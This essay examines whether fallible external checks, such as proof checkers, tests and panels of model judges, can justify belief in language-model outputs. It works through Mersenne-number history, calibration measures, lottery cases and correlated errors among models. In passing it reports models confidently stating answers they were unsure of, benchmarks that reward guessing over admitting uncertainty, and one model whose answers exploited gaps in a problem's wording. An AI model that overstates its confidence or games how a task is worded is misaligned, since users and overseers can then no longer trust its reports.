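# Whether external verification can give machine outputs justified belief

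## Facts, hypotheses, verified results and verdicts

External verification means checking a claim by a procedure other than the one that produced it. Auditors do this when they examine a firm's accounts, as do laboratories when they repeat another laboratory's experiment. Much of the recent need for it comes from language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and compose mathematical proofs. Their answers are equally fluent whether right or wrong, so people check them with proof checkers (programs that inspect every step of a formal proof), tests, published sources, a second model that looks for mistakes, or a committee's ruling. Any of these checks can go wrong. Whether they can still give anyone good reason to believe a machine's output is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and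 justified belief.

A machine's output is at first only a string of words, digits or code. It becomes a claim when somebody reads it as a statement that something is true. In everyday speech, people then fail to distinguish between several different things they might say about the claim.

A *fact* is what is the case, whether or not anyone believes it or has checked it. A *hypothesis* is a claim that somebody has put forward but nobody has yet supported well enough for outright belief, though it may be true. A *verified result* is a claim that has passed a stated check. It may still be false, because the check may have given the wrong result. An *authoritative verdict* is a ruling by a body entitled to settle a question for some purpose, such as a court deciding who must pay or a jury deciding who wins a prize. The ruling may be final and still be mistaken.

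### One number from 1644 to 1903

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself; other whole numbers above 1 are composite. In 1644 Marin Mersenne, a French friar, claimed that the exponents p up to 257 for which 2^p − 1 is prime are 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 31, 67, 127 and 257. He wrongly included 67 and 257, and he left out 61, 89 and 107.

By listing 67, Mersenne claimed that 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime. He had slight grounds for this. Archibald, in *Mersenne's Numbers*, reproduces a rule that Mersenne published in 1647, by which 2^p − 1 is prime whenever the prime p exceeds an even power of 2 by 3 or less. Since 67 is 2^6 + 3, it qualifies. Mersenne gave no proof of the rule, which is false, and he admitted that "all time would not suffice for the test" for numbers of 15 or 20 digits, while this one has 21. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*,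 concludes that Mersenne obviously did not check his whole list. The claim was therefore a hypothesis, and its credibility came mostly from Mersenne's reputation. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas, who did more than anyone in the nineteenth century to make such claims testable, at first accepted the list as correct. He supposed that Mersenne had a method that was later lost, and according to Corry he still thought so after others had shown that 61 was missing from the list.

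Lucas's own method needs no search for divisors. Start with 3; to get each new term, square the last one, subtract 2, and keep only the remainder on division by the number under test. For 2^7 − 1, which is 127, the terms run 3, 7, 47, 48, 16, 0. The zero in sixth place, one less than the exponent, proves that 127 is prime. For 2^11 − 1, which is 2047, the tenth term is 1034. Because it is not zero, 2047 is composite, and yet nothing in the calculation points to its factors, 23 and 89. (Lucas's theorems, as contemporaries complained, covered only the inference from a zero to a prime. The reverse inference also holds for exponents such as 11 and 67, and *Mersenne Numbers* (1987) credits D. H. Lehmer with a full proof of a refined test in 1930.)

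The date when Lucas applied this to 2^67 − 1 is less certain than the usual account suggests. Dickson (1919), in *History of the Theory of Numbers*, says that Lucas proved the number composite in 1876, and this date is still commonly repeated. But Décaillot (1998), in *L'arithméticien Édouard Lucas (1842–1891)*, quotes Lucas in 1877 still hoping to find out whether Mersenne was right about the number, and in 1878 still promising to publish the working. Corry sees no evidence that would settle whether Lucas ever did the calculation correctly. In his 1891 textbook, Lucas announced on one page that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are both composite, presumably having checked them by the same method. He was right about 2^67 − 1, but R. E. Powers proved in 1911 that 2^89 − 1 is prime, so one of the two checks had failed.

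The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole settled the matter differently. On 31 October 1903 he read a paper to the American Mathematical Society, and in print Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, treats Lucas's announcement as a "prediction" that guided the work. A first search through sixteen million candidates found nothing. He then looked for a way to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, which splits at once into two factors, and arrived at

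193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The product is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which equals 2^67 − 1. In a popular story, Cole does this multiplication on a blackboard in silence and sits down to applause. Corry distrusts the story because its only source is the unreliable Eric Temple Bell and the published paper contains much more than a multiplication. The story's logic is still sound, because the two factors are a certificate, an object supplied with a claim that lets others check the claim without trusting its author. Checking Cole's result takes one multiplication, whereas checking Lucas's meant repeating dozens of squarings of very large numbers.

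### The same factors from a language model

Suppose that someone asks a language model whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, and the model prints those two factors.

The number 2^67 − 1 is composite regardless of what the model does. It was composite in 1644, when Mersenne claimed it was prime. The model's output counts as a hypothesis only if someone reads it as a claim, for example that these two numbers multiply to 2^67 − 1, and withholds full belief until there is better support. A reader who knows Cole's paper already has that support, so whether a claim is a hypothesis depends partly on who is considering it and what evidence they have.

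A model's claim that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 becomes a verified result only when somebody checks it. One check, casting out nines, involves adding the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remains, then seeing whether those single digits multiply correctly. Both factors reduce to 1, and so does 2^67 − 1, so the claim passes. It would also pass if the model had swapped two digits and printed 193,770,721 for the smaller factor, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum. Full multiplication would catch that mistake. Readers therefore learn little from the word "verified" unless they know which check was used.

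The full multiplication shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite, since both factors are greater than 1, but it does not show that the factors are themselves prime. They are, but if a model's output includes "and this is the complete factorisation", that is a further claim and needs its own check.

A verdict requires a body with standing and a question it is entitled to settle. A competition jury could rule on whether the model's answer counts as a valid entry, but no committee can rule on what two numbers multiply to. If the jury made an arithmetic mistake and rejected the answer, the entry might be lost for good, but 2^67 − 1 would still be composite. Mersenne never issued a verdict in this sense, because he had a reputation but no office that entitled him to decide which numbers are prime.

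### True by luck

To believe something is to take it to be so. A belief is true if what is believed is so, and justified if the believer has enough support for it to hold it outright. Philosophers long discussed the idea that knowledge is justified true belief.

In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a short paper against that definition. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but hardly anyone would say that he knows it, because his grounds concern Jones and the belief is true only by a coincidence about Smith.

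Something close to a real Gettier case occurred with Mersenne numbers. In 1914 the French calculator E. Fauquembergue published his working for 2^101 − 1, which he found to be composite. A reader in the 1930s who believed him had a true belief that was justified by any ordinary standard. But *Mersenne Numbers* reports that in 1952 Robinson's program for SWAC, an early computer, showed the computation to be incorrect. After an error in this test, the later remainders are more or less arbitrary, and an arbitrary remainder of up to 31 digits is almost never zero, so a faulty calculation will nearly always indicate "composite", even for a prime. Fauquembergue's answer was therefore right by luck, though the coincidence is smaller than in Gettier's story because most of these numbers are composite anyway (only 12 of the 55 prime exponents up to 257 give primes). The reader's grounds were still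 no good, and nobody at the time could tell.

Many philosophers have since tried to add a condition that rules out luck, but they have not agreed on one. Justified belief is a weaker standard than knowledge, because a person can meet it by relying sensibly on a check that, unknown to them, went wrong.

### Warrant and what takes it away

*Warrant* is a belief's good epistemic standing. It may come from reasons the believer can give, as when someone has done the multiplication, or from the reliability of the source, as when someone reads the answer off a good calculator without knowing how it works. Process reliabilism holds that this kind of reliability is enough for justification. Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" more narrowly, for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. In the broader sense, warrant comes in degrees, and a justified belief is one with enough of it to be held outright.

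Warrant can also be lost through a *defeater*, which is information that removes it. The errors about the exponents 89 and 101 illustrate the two kinds. Someone who in 1900 believed, on Lucas's word, that 2^89 − 1 is composite, and who then read Powers's proof in 1911, met a rebutting defeater, which is evidence against the claim itself. Someone who in 1951 believed, on Fauquembergue's word, that 2^101 − 1 is composite, and who then learned only that his arithmetic was faulty, met an undercutting defeater, which left the claim as likely as if he had never done the calculation. That person should stop relying on his work but has no reason to conclude that the number is prime. When a proof collapses, people often mistake the flaw in the proof for evidence against the claim.

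Anyone who believed Lucas's result about 89 before 1911 was wrong, but under *fallibilism* that alone does not make the belief unjustified. Fallibilism is the view that a belief can be justified, or even be knowledge, on grounds that do not guarantee its truth. The main argument for it is that very few beliefs would be justified if justification required certainty. Nobody could justifiably believe the product of Cole's factors after working it out by hand, because people make mistakes, and repeating the work makes an error less likely but does not rule it out. Lucas found that 2^127 − 1 is prime, but admitted that he had verified it only once. Corry estimates that the work took between 170 and 300 hours, using pawns on a board of 127 by 127 squares, with no lasting record of the intermediate steps. Lucas could not be certain, but he had a sound method, practice on smaller numbers, and a final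 zero, which a mistake would have been very unlikely to produce. Those grounds seem enough to justify believing the result, which Fauquembergue confirmed in 1914.

The standard objection to fallibilism is that someone who says "I know it, but I may be wrong" sounds as if they are taking back the claim to know. This has some force against fallible knowledge but much less against fallible justification, because "I have good reason to believe it, but I may be wrong" is an ordinary and sensible thing to say.

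### Finishing a check and believing the result

One more confusion is worth clearing away, because the word "verified" invites it. People use it to say that someone has done the checking, and also to say that the claim came through. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, build a framework for researchers who delegate work to language models, and it keeps these apart. For a candidate claim g, V(g) is 1 when the required checking, under human control, is complete, and 0 when it is not. Only then does the researcher make a final assessment of how well the evidence supports the claim, and after that comes a decision whether to present it as warranted, which sets P(g) to 1 or 0. R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it. The central condition is

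P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅.

Nobody may present a claim as warranted unless the checking is complete and at least one identifiable person is accountable for the claim. This applies however much of the work a machine did. Completing the checks does not oblige anyone to present the claim.

V(g) = 1 is therefore a weaker status than "verified result". If a researcher multiplies a model's two factors and gets the wrong number, the checking is complete and V(g) is 1, but the claim has failed. Stoyanov and Ilieva include a case like this, in which completed verification shows that a claim lacks support. The researcher may revise the claim, but the revised claim needs its own verification. In another of their cases, the final assessment is mixed, and the researcher may still report the result if they state its uncertainty honestly.

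Mathematicians distinguished these steps long before anyone labelled them with letters. Archibald records that in 1922 Maurice Kraïtchik calculated that 2^257 − 1 is composite but would not guarantee that his conclusion was accurate. Lehmer later showed that the number is composite, but Kraïtchik's caution was reasonable because the computation was long and had not been independently repeated.

The framework leaves two gaps that matter for belief. First, V(g) is binary, so it doesn't measure how good a check was, and Stoyanov and Ilieva leave measures of verification quality to future work. Casting out nines and full multiplication would both give V(g) = 1 if each were the "required" check. Second, the framework's condition governs what researchers may tell others, but a person may privately believe a claim they would not yet publish, or may only need to decide whether to rely on an answer.

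What follows is about that decision. When a fallible external checker accepts a machine's claim, under what conditions does a person have enough warrant from that acceptance to believe the claim outright?

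## Why a confident output is not yet knowledge

Nobody would need to check a model's claim if the model's confidence were reason enough to believe it. People often rely on a human expert's confidence in this way, since someone who has learned from past mistakes tends to hesitate when they are likely to be wrong. For language models, however, "confidence" covers three different things, and none of them is the probability that the claim is true.

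### Word probabilities, stated confidence and tone

A language model builds its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability at each step for every token that could come next. Suppose someone asks whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, and the model gives 50% to the answer "composite", 30% to "not prime" and 20% to "prime". The first two answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 80%, though neither wording has more than 50%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this split between wordings among the reasons why token probabilities are hard to read as confidence in a claim. Another is that later training and the method for picking tokens can skew the probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning deals with the first problem, but the resulting 80%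 only measures how often the model would give that answer. If most of its training text had repeated Mersenne's mistaken claim that the number is prime, the model might well give 80% to "prime".

The second kind of confidence is the number a model prints when asked how sure it is. The model produces this number in the same way as the answer itself. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect how the request is worded. It also need not match the word probabilities. According to Hu and colleagues, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will correctly print 70% when asked about the coin, but the probabilities from which it picks "heads" or "tails" don't match that figure.

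A confident tone gives no numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. No single answer looked like a guess, though comparing the three would show that at least two were wrong.

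### Measuring calibration

Stated confidence could still be useful if it were calibrated, meaning that it matched the share of claims that are true. Write C for the confidence attached to a claim, and let Z be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c,

Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c.

Of the claims with 70% confidence, 70% are then true. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers usually sort its n answers into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

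ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 40 right, which is 80%. On the other 50 it states 60% and gets 35 right, which is 70%. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10.

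The result depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 75%, so the error is zero.

A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the confidence scores help anyone pick out the right answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point with a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but right and wrong answers get the same score. For example, only 12 of the 55 prime exponents up to 257 give Mersenne primes, so a program that printed "composite, 78% confident" for all 55 would be almost perfectly calibrated without doing any arithmetic.

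Word probabilities and stated confidence can differ considerably on the same measure. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two in seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for word probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. Both errors in African languages are very high, so neither kind of confidence would have been safe to rely on.

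### Why models guess

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, which produces a *base model* that imitates the statistical distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will normally make errors even if that text contains none. They relate generating statements to what looks like an easier task, in which a classifier sees a statement and must decide whether it is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the share of errors in what the model generates, and err_iiv the share of test statements that it classifies wrongly. Then

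err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the statements the model accepts.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the classifier accepts errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. In the second, the classifier rejects valid statements. If the rejected statements have a high total probability under the training distribution, they also have a high total probability under the model, to within δ. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives the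 formula. Generating valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them, and where true and false statements look alike, a base model will produce false ones.

The formula allows a model to avoid all errors by always printing "I don't know", but such a model would have a large δ, and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. This is a different sense of calibration, which concerns how closely the model's output resembles the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain. A model could meet that standard perfectly and still repeat the documents' mistakes.

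Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing: the share of items that occur only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Where many birthdays occur once, many others do not occur at all, and for those the model can only guess. With N training examples and sr for the share of facts that occur once, the bound is

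err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. With a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the corrections come to about two percentage points, so the 20% becomes 18%.

These results cover base models only. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which printed "I don't know" for everything else, would never invent anything. Later training could teach a language model to hold back in a similar way, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then scores better on average than abstaining. They propose that each question should state a threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess that is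 right with probability p then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average. This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points.

The argument about scoring shows what the tests reward, but not how much of today's overconfidence they cause. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit the argument. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibrated afterwards.

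### One hundred conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested stated confidence on problems whose answers nobody could look up. On 12 August 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra compiled 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces with differential equations. Half were little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each conjecture a probability that it would solve it, by proof or counterexample, and included only those it rated at 50% or higher. It then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with access to the literature and computation. A separate copy of the model checked each claimed solution. All the solutions that counted have formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, though some of these proofs take geometric facts as assumptions.

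The researchers left 13 problems out of the analysis. Eight already had solutions before the model gave its probabilities, including two the model found while compiling the list. Three had no clear true-or-false content. In the other two, the model's answer exploited a gap in how the team had worded the problem. For the remaining 87, the stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine (10.3%).

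| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

The expected calibration error is 0.513. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.351. Lower is better, and stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. The probabilities still contained some information. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one has the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

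The nine successes are a small sample, and they are not independent, since three came from one line of argument and two from another. The way the problems were chosen probably also made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that picks the problems that seem easiest to it will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The probabilities were forecasts of success, so they do not show how well the model would have judged a finished proof.

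In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) compared models' stated confidence in finished answers with their accuracy on a chart-reading quiz, using 102 scored answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average stated confidence of 97.9% and an accuracy of 97.1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same confidence, 97.8%, but an accuracy of 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy. These are averages over the whole quiz, so errors in opposite directions may cancel, as in the one-bin example. But a reader who sees "98%" still has to know which model produced it and how accurate that model has been before.

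A record on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones either. Sánchez also had six models answer questions from a folder of financial documents that mixed relevant and irrelevant pages. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, between 38% and 71% of answers were right, and Sánchez describes the stated confidence as the same for right and wrong answers. This evidence is thinner because there were only seven such questions, and Sánchez found that the grading program's verdicts affected several conclusions.

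### The lottery problem

Developers may well fix much of models' miscalibration, so suppose a model is perfectly calibrated. If it makes a claim with 99% confidence, a reader who knows its record but has no other evidence about the claim is justified in being 99% confident too. That confidence is useful for deciding what odds to accept and whether a further check is worthwhile. But the reader may still not know that the claim is true.

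Philosophers study this difficulty with lotteries. In a standard case, which Zhao (2026), in *Solving the Lottery Problem*, retells, Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery with very long odds. Before she hears the result, she believes that her ticket has lost, because a win is so unlikely. She is right, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know it. If she had read the result in a newspaper, they would say that she did, although newspapers may well misprint results more often than such a ticket wins. The trouble with her belief therefore can't be that its probability is too low. (Many lawyers are similarly reluctant to decide cases on statistics alone.)

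Philosophers disagree more about whether Lottie is at least justified in believing outright that she has lost. The same reasoning applies to every ticket, so someone who followed it through would believe that each ticket had lost while knowing that one had won. Readers of a calibrated model would be in a similar position. Of 1,000 claims at 99.9% confidence, about one will be false, so a reader who believes them all should also expect to have a false belief among them. Some philosophers conclude that high probability alone never justifies outright belief. *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* (2020) defends the opposite view, that a ticket holder is justified in believing, and even knows, that the ticket will lose.

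### Would the answer have been different?

Two well-known proposals for what Lottie's belief lacks are sensitivity and safety. A belief is *sensitive* if the person, using the same method, would not hold it if it were false. Lottie's is insensitive, because she would have believed the same thing if she had won. A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false. More exactly, it is true whenever the person forms it by the same method in a possible situation close to the actual one. Lottie's belief is also unsafe, because a few lottery balls could easily have fallen differently. Proponents of each condition hold that knowledge requires it, partly to exclude the kind of luck found in Gettier cases.

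A calibrated output can pass both the sensitivity and safety tests, or fail both, at the same level of confidence. A calibrated model with no information about an obscure man's birthday might print, with 99.7% confidence (364/365), that he was not born on 7 March. If he was born on 9 March, a reader who believes the output has a true belief. But the belief is not sensitive, because the model would have printed the same thing if he had been born on 7 March, and it is not safe, because he could easily have been born two days earlier. The model might also print, with 99.7% confidence, that Albert Einstein was born on 14 March. Belief in this output is sensitive, because if Einstein had been born on another day, reference works would give that day, and so would a model trained on them. It is also safe, because with so many texts in agreement, an error could not easily have crept in.

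Mathematical claims need different treatment. Because 2^67 − 1 cannot be prime, any belief that it is composite passes both tests automatically, even if it comes from the program that prints "composite" every time. Many defenders of safety therefore ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about a similar question. That program could, because it would also print "composite" for 2^61 − 1, which is prime.

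Zhao argues that neither condition identifies the underlying problem. Kattie buys a ticket from a machine that, unknown to her, pays out at once if the ticket wins. She believes her ticket has lost, based only on the odds. Her belief is sensitive, because the machine would have paid her if she had won, but she knows no more than Lottie does. Jimmy's lottery company has run out of funds and secretly plans to name an unsold ticket as the winner. His belief that he will lose is safe, since he could not easily win, but he doesn't know it either. Zhao prefers *explanationism*, the view that a person knows something only if its truth is an important part of why they believe it. This fits the two birthdays. Einstein's birth on 14 March is part of why the model prints that date, whereas the obscure man's birthday had no influence on the output about him.

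### Calibrated confidence as ordinary evidence

One can object that this standard is too strict. People form beliefs based on thermometers, newspapers and medical tests, even though these are sometimes wrong too. A source that is right 99% of the time is more reliable than many they already trust. Philosophers also have trouble explaining why ordinary evidence can give us knowledge when the odds against a lottery ticket cannot. Zhao and Baumann (2020), in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, argue that current safety accounts cannot exclude lottery beliefs without also excluding obvious cases of knowledge from past experience.

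The reply is right that a source can be acceptable despite some remaining risk of error, which is the standard fallibilist view. It also works for beliefs about probability. Zhao describes a ticket holder, Cindy, who knows the odds and plausibly knows that she is *unlikely* to win. Similarly, someone with good evidence that a model is calibrated can know that its claim is very likely true, which is enough for many decisions.

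The reply is weaker as a case for believing the claim itself. A thermometer reading is good evidence about today's temperature because it would have been different on a colder day. A confidence figure may depend on the facts this way, as it does for Einstein, or it may only reflect how often claims of that sort are true. The reader can't tell which from the number. Someone who learned that the "composite" program never reads its input would have no reason to doubt the 78%, but would stop treating its answer as evidence about 2^67 − 1 in particular.

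Even calibrated confidence depends on outside checks. To find out whether a model is calibrated, somebody has to compare many of its past answers with proofs, measurements, documents or some other evidence besides the model's own confidence. The result applies to a new claim only if that claim resembles the ones they checked.

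## How a fallible check changes what one should believe

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. A checker then accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 360, and 10% of the wrong ones, which is 60. Of the 420 answers it accepts, 360 are right. If someone knows only these rates and that the checker accepted a particular answer, they should be 85.7% confident in that answer, up from 40% before the check.

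To state this generally, write p for the probability that a claim is true before the check, a for the *true-accept rate* (the share of true claims that the checker accepts) and b for the false-accept rate. A claim is true and accepted with probability pa, and false and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. Dividing one by the other gives

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × a/b.

This is Bayes' theorem written with odds. In the example, 0.4/0.6 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, so the odds are six to one, a probability of 6/7, or 0.857. A rejection instead multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is 1/9 here, leaving a probability of about 0.07.

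### How low the false-accept rate must be

At 85.7%, one accepted answer in seven is wrong, which is too many for outright belief on most questions that matter. But b need not be zero to do better. If a person wants a probability of at least t before believing something outright, the checker is good enough when

b ≤ a × p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t.

If 40% of a model's claims are true (p = 0.4) and the checker accepts 90% of the true ones (a = 0.9), it can accept at most 3.2% of the false ones (b) for an accepted claim to be 95% likely to be true (t = 0.95). For t = 0.99, the limit is 0.6%. A checker that accepts one in 200 false claims would bring the probability to 99.2%. An accepted claim is much less likely to be right when the model attempts hard problems and only 1% of its claimed solutions are right. The same checker's acceptance then brings the probability to about 65%.

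People often have no agreed value for p, which stops them from agreeing on the final probability. The rule is still useful because they can agree on a/b, which measures how strongly the acceptance supports the claim, and each can apply it to their own value of p.

High probability alone was not enough in the lottery cases, and the same difficulty could arise here. If 99.2% of a model's claims are true, a useless checker that accepts everything yields accepted claims exactly as probable as those in the example above, but it would have accepted any of them had they been false. The better checker would have accepted a false claim only once in 200 times. A low b therefore makes a belief based on the check track the truth, roughly as the sensitivity condition demands. The true-accept rate matters less for this. A checker that accepts 9% of true claims and 1% of false ones also gives 85.7% in the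 original example, and although it rejects most true claims, it rarely accepts a false one.

### Adding a second checker

Suppose a second checker, with the same rates as the first, also accepts the answer. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds that the answer is correct rise by another factor of nine, to 54 to 1, or a probability of 98.2%. Independence here means that the second checker is no more likely to accept a false claim if the first accepted it, and that its verdicts on true claims are also unrelated to the first one's.

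Now suppose the second checker accepts 60% of the false claims that passed the first checker, and still accepts 90% of the true ones. The odds become 6 × 0.9/0.6 = 9, so the probability is only 90%. Nobody could discover the 60% rate from the second checker's own record, because it still accepts 10% of all false claims.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. When both have the false-accept rate b and their errors have correlation ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), it comes to

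b² + ρ · b(1 − b).

Dividing by b gives the share of the first checker's false acceptances that the second one repeats, b + ρ(1 − b). The 60% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. As b falls towards zero, this share falls towards ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, a second acceptance can therefore multiply the odds by at most four, even if each checker alone almost never errs.

Correlations of this size are common among language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their outputs. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. With a correlation of 0.25, the probability that the claim in the example is true after two acceptances is about 94%, instead of 98.2%.

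Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, though random picks would match only a third of the time. A model that checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two accepts a wrong answer exactly when it has made the same mistake. If it also gets half of the generator's failed questions wrong, a 60% match means it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers (b = 0.30), compared with 17% if its mistakes were random. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

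Newer results mostly agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a model makes fewer errors when it reasons before answering, but its wrong answers are more alike. Agreement between its attempts is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

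How much a whole panel is worth can be estimated from the average correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth gives

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

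When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But average correlations between pairs of models can make a large panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, finds that on open-ended questions they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

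Choosing checkers from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) likewise finds that a shared training lineage does not predict correlated errors.

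Combining checkers that work in different ways may be a better choice. *Theoria* (2026) compares a checker that examines an argument one change at a time with models that judge the argument as a whole. These methods failed on largely different problems. Of the answers that both kinds of checker accepted, 95–96% were right, four or five percentage points more than any one method achieved, but more than half of the problems were left without an accepted answer. Only 15 problems produced any errors, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

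Shared errors can sometimes be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for instance the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for the rate at which both models accept a false claim. The method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those cases will make up most of the shared errors of models that rarely contradict themselves.

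Asking more judges about the same answer raises the same issue. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied majority votes over repeated calls to a randomly chosen model judge. On a set of mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the ratio of the two rates, a/b, fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote reliably accepts most such answers. On graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and improved the results.

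### Trying again until an answer passes

Many systems respond to a rejection by having the model try again. Suppose half of the questions are answerable, and the model gets each of these right with probability 0.8 per attempt but never gets the others right. The checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, as before, and the system stops at the first acceptance. With one attempt, 40% of answers are right, so 85.7% of accepted answers are right, and this share falls as the system allows more attempts.

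| Attempts allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 56% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 70% | 69.0% |
| 10 | 83% | 58.9% |
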